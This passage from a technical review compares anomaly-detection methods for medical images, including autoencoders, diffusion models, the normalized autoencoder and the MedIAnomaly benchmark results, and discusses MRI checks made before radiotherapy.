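| Brighter: 0.50, 0.60, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Pixel subtraction cannot distinguish the two rows. SSIM gives the scrambled row the worst possible score and the brighter row a nearly perfect one. It can therefore reveal the scrambled tissue that the residual map missed in Meissen's disc experiments, but it can overlook a smooth change in brightness, which is how many lesions appear on MRI.

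A perceptual score compares the input image with its reconstruction using features from a network pretrained on everyday photographs. A feature autoencoder such as FAE reconstructs those features instead of the image. The features capture texture and shape, so a lesion with normal brightness may still stand out. But each feature describes an area of the image, so small lesions blur into the surrounding tissue and the regions marked as anomalous are too large.

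### Distance in the latent space, and the normalized autoencoder

An anomaly score can also measure how unusual the latent vector is, without using the reconstruction. This helped Nakao's group on chest X-rays but not Pinon's on Parkinson's disease. Cai and colleagues tested it on all seven *MedIAnomaly* datasets by drawing a boundary around the latent vectors of normal images, and found the normal and abnormal vectors mixed together. They think this is why memory networks, which rely on abnormal vectors being different from normal ones, fail on medical images.

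The normalized autoencoder, from *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, attacks the cause directly, by training the network to have a high error away from the data. It turns the reconstruction error $E(x)$ into a probability:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)/T}}{Z}$$

$T$ is a constant, and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-E(x)/T}$ over all possible images. Training raises the probability of the normal images. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the network can't do this by giving every image a low error.

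In the two-pixel example, the linear network had zero error along an infinite line, so $Z$ would be infinite and the probability would be undefined. To make $Z$ finite, the error has to rise somewhere along the line, and (10, 10) would no longer be scored as normal. In practice, a program searches for images that the current network reconstructs well, and training raises the error on those that are unlike the data.

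The normalized autoencoder is the only remedy here that targets claim 2 without a model of what disease looks like. *A Normalized Autoencoder for LHC Triggers* reports that the method detects both simpler and more complex jets, which corrects the complexity bias that Finke's group found. Both papers used small pictures or jet images, not scans. The search can miss some of the abnormal images that the network reconstructs well, and it gets harder as images get larger. Disease that differs only slightly from healthy anatomy may also keep a low error.

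### Thirty methods on seven collections

The *MedIAnomaly* benchmark tests most of these remedies on seven collections of chest X-rays, brain MRI, and retinal, skin and lymph-node images, with three training runs per method. Cai and colleagues left two popular collections out of the benchmark because they considered them too easy. In one of them, Hyper-Kvasir, normal images have a green thumbnail in a corner, which most abnormal images lack, and a plain autoencoder reaches an AUROC of 0.995.

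The thirty methods reconstruct images, reconstruct features, or learn from artificial lesions and pretrained features. The table gives the image-level AUROC for some of these methods, and its last column gives their pixel-level average precision on BraTS.

| Method | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | Retina | Skin | Lymph nodes | BraTS images | BraTS pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness alone | 0.458 | 0.463 | 0.804 | 0.413 | 0.512 | 0.521 | 0.668 | 0.630 |
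| Plain, squared error | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.790 | 0.745 | 0.368 | 0.826 | 0.332 |
| Plain, SSIM | 0.809 | 0.545 | 0.927 | 0.676 | 0.770 | 0.380 | 0.803 | 0.257 |
| Plain, perceptual | 0.875 | 0.753 | 0.957 | 0.856 | 0.684 | 0.761 | 0.851 | 0.448 |
| Plain, divided by uncertainty | 0.865 | 0.769 | 0.944 | 0.808 | 0.701 | 0.606 | 0.830 | 0.222 |
| Denoising, coarse noise | 0.861 | 0.686 | 0.832 | 0.716 | 0.700 | 0.654 | 0.859 | 0.755 |
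| Diffusion, Gaussian noise | 0.523 | 0.412 | 0.399 | 0.412 | 0.731 | 0.437 | 0.688 | 0.100 |
| Diffusion, simplex noise | 0.794 | 0.555 | 0.672 | 0.585 | 0.667 | 0.706 | 0.827 | 0.534 |
| AutoDDPM | 0.836 | 0.694 | 0.927 | 0.724 | 0.737 | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.601 |
| FAE, SSIM of features | 0.911 | 0.702 | 0.932 | 0.846 | 0.772 | 0.397 | 0.816 | 0.504 |
| CutPaste | 0.682 | 0.570 | 0.926 | 0.630 | 0.733 | 0.413 | 0.534 | – |
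| AnatPaste | 0.884 | 0.710 | 0.951 | 0.718 | 0.807 | 0.566 | 0.737 | – |
| Pretrained features, no reconstruction | 0.870 | 0.674 | 0.972 | 0.805 | 0.717 | 0.732 | 0.728 | – |

The perceptual score averages 0.820 over the seven collections and the squared error averages 0.690, using the same small autoencoder for both. Its reconstructions look badly distorted. Cai and colleagues used each measure as the training loss as well as the score, so the gain may come partly from the training. No score was best on every collection, and the perceptual score was worse than the squared error on skin.

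Diffusion with Gaussian noise produced the most accurate reconstructions in the comparison, including of lesions, but had the worst results overall. On the retinal and skin photographs, the plain autoencoder beat every diffusion model. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which covers only abnormalities that resemble it. Accurate reconstruction helped only on lymph node images, probably because tumor cells differ from normal cells in shape and a blurred reconstruction loses both.

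As in Kascenas's retest, only the denoising autoencoder beats brightness alone at marking tumor pixels. Its average for flagging whole images is 0.758, and the perceptual score does better. The best method for outlining bright tumors can therefore be an ordinary one for screening X-rays.

More realistic artificial lesions worked better on RSNA, where AnatPaste scored 20 points higher than the cruder CutPaste. But AnatPaste also had the highest score of all thirty methods on skin photographs, although its patches imitate lung disease, so good results do not prove that the artificial lesions looked like the real ones. Networks that learned to mark pasted patches pixel by pixel had an average precision of at most 0.149 on BraTS, less than half the plain autoencoder's.

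The method in the last row does not reconstruct images, and its only training on scans is fitting a single Gaussian to the features of normal images. Its average of 0.785 suggests that much of the gain from perceptual scores and feature autoencoders comes from the pretrained network. Its best result, on Brain Tumor, is the least trustworthy because that dataset's normal and abnormal images come partly from different sources.

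### Do the models learn healthy anatomy?

A detection score does not show whether a network has replaced a lesion with healthy tissue or only failed to draw it. Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, therefore judged the reconstructions themselves, using three measures:

- The restoration quality index compares unseen healthy scans with their reconstructions by a perceptual score, which tests claim 1.
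- The anomaly-to-healthy index measures how much closer a set of diseased scans comes to a set of healthy ones after reconstruction.
- The conservation and correction index is high if the network preserves healthy tissue and changes the lesion.

The third index is the harmonic mean of $S_H$ and $S_H - S_A$, where $S_H$ is the structural similarity in healthy areas and $S_A$ is the structural similarity inside the lesion. A network that copies everything has $S_H = S_A = 1$ and scores 0. With $S_H = 0.9$ and $S_A = 0.4$, the index is 0.64. A network that filled the lesion with nonsense could get the same score, because any change that lowers $S_A$ raises the index.

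They trained fourteen models on T1 scans of healthy people and tested them on 420 stroke patients and on 171 abnormalities in 13 categories, each marked with a box. The table gives a selection of the results. As in the group's earlier study, marking a tenth of the box counted as a detection, and F1 also penalizes false alarms on healthy tissue.

| Model | Found, of 171 | F1 | Edema found, of 18 | Strokes, best Dice |
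|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, spatial code | 25 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.034 |
| Masked autoencoder | 84 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.122 |
| Variational | 90 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.058 |
| Diffusion, Gaussian noise | 114 | 0.15 | 5 | 0.082 |
| Diffusion, simplex noise | 133 | 0.23 | 14 | 0.178 |
| Reversed autoencoder | 142 | 0.40 | 12 | 0.145 |
| Patched diffusion | 153 | 0.28 | 17 | 0.170 |
| PHANES | 157 | 0.39 | 16 | 0.218 |
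| AutoDDPM | 159 | 0.42 | 16 | 0.183 |

PHANES and AutoDDPM, which redraw only suspicious areas, also did well on the three measures. Across all models, the measures together predicted detection better than the restoration quality index alone, since a network that only copies its input can also score well on that index. Among the five weakest models, better restoration went with worse detection. The measures are partly linked to detection by design, because the third index uses the outlines of the lesions and rises when the network changes the lesions, which is also what a residual map detects.

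Sixteen radiologists, three of them experienced, then rated 180 images, 30 real and 30 from each of five models, without knowing which were which. Their ratings of realism and quality agreed very closely with the restoration quality index, while their ratings of health agreed less closely with the anomaly-to-healthy index. They judged the reversed autoencoder's images about as healthy as real ones, yet its anomaly-to-healthy index was 0.16, compared with 0.49 for AutoDDPM, because the index is also lower when images vary too little.

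This is good evidence that the better models replace many lesions with plausible healthy tissue, but it covers only one middle slice per patient. The models still segmented small strokes very poorly, with a best Dice score of 0.086 for those under 71 pixels.

### Which remedies stop disease from being copied

The table sorts the remedies by the claim they support and by what they take for granted about disease.

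| Remedy | Claim | Assumption about disease | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-noise denoising | 2 | A local blob, too bright or too dark | Enlarged structures, many small lesions |
| Diffusion | 2 | The noise drowns it | Lesions larger or smoother than the noise |
| Masking and redrawing | 2 | It fits inside the mask, and the rest is healthy | Diffuse disease, lesions the first pass overlooks |
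| Artificial lesions | 2, or direct detection | It resembles the artificial lesions | Anything else |
| Normalized autoencoder | 2 | None stated | Disease close to healthy anatomy |
| SSIM | 3 | It disturbs local patterns | Smooth changes in brightness |
| Pretrained features | 3, partly 2 | It changes texture or shape over an area | Small lesions |
| Dividing by the expected error | 3 | It lies where errors are usually small | Disease along edges |

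The remedies for claim 3 compare the pixels, windows or features of an image with those of its reconstruction, so they cannot detect a lesion that the network copies exactly. The remedies for claim 2 remove some disease from the reconstruction, but most learn to do this by training on a substitute for disease, so they lose some of the promised ability to find anomalies that nobody anticipated.

Feature autoencoders fall between changing the training task and changing the anomaly score. Cai and colleagues argue that lesions deviate more in feature space and are therefore harder to reconstruct. But FAE's AUROC of 0.397 on lymph nodes shows that anomalies can be easy to reconstruct in feature space too.

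### Checking scans before radiotherapy

A detector trained on normal images can also flag scans that other software isn't meant to process. Some hospitals plan prostate radiotherapy from MRI alone, using programs that convert the MRI into the synthetic CT scan needed to calculate the dose. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* (Kadhim, Rogowski and colleagues, 2026) shows a case where such a program drew soft tissue in place of a patient's metal hip implant. The program isn't approved for patients with hip implants, so it should never receive a scan like this.

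Their detector learned from routine scans of 384 prostate cancer patients, all from one scanner. "Normal" here means suitable for the workflow, not free of disease. One network turns each slice into a grid of codebook entries, and a transformer learns to predict hidden entries from the visible ones. For a new scan, the system computes two scores:

- It hides part of the entries, lets the transformer fill them in, draws the resulting "healed" image and measures its perceptual difference from the scan. It flags pixels where this difference is unusually large compared with normal scans.
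- It measures how improbable the transformer finds the entries that the scan actually produced.

The final score counts the flagged pixels from both. The AUROC was 0.97 for artificial faults such as noise, blur and motion, and 0.95 for 36 real cases, including hip implants, cropped images and wrong scan settings. A separate version trained for brain MRI had an AUROC of 0.81 for abnormalities. That figure is probably optimistic, because the evaluation used the slice in which each marked abnormality was largest.

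Kadhim and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 90.9% for the real pelvic cases at a threshold that flagged 5% of normal scans. They also say the system missed all five patients with a hydrogel spacer, a gel that doctors inject to move the rectum away from the prostate. They suggest that the gel looks too much like normal variation in this area. Five misses among 36 cases would limit sensitivity to 86%, so the two results must come from different counts or thresholds. They did not test whether a high score predicts an error in the synthetic CT or the treatment plan, which a hospital would need to know.

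The two scores form a small ensemble, in which each is meant to catch anomalies the other misses. Kadhim and colleagues found that improbable entries revealed implants and masses best, while the perceptual difference was better for motion and noise. They also cite a 2025 study by Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim, which combined several models and several error measures to find artificial faults in brain MRI. In that study, the best measure depended on the type of fault, and local faults were harder to find than faults across the whole image.

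Ensembles of one model at several settings help less. Behrendt's group averaged a diffusion model's reconstructions from noise levels 250, 500 and 750. The Dice score rose from 0.176 to 0.202 for strokes, but only from 0.494 to 0.503 for tumors and from 0.096 to 0.097 for multiple sclerosis. Combining detectors helps when they fail on different cases. Both of Kadhim's scores missed the hydrogel spacers, and adding the scores together did not detect them either.
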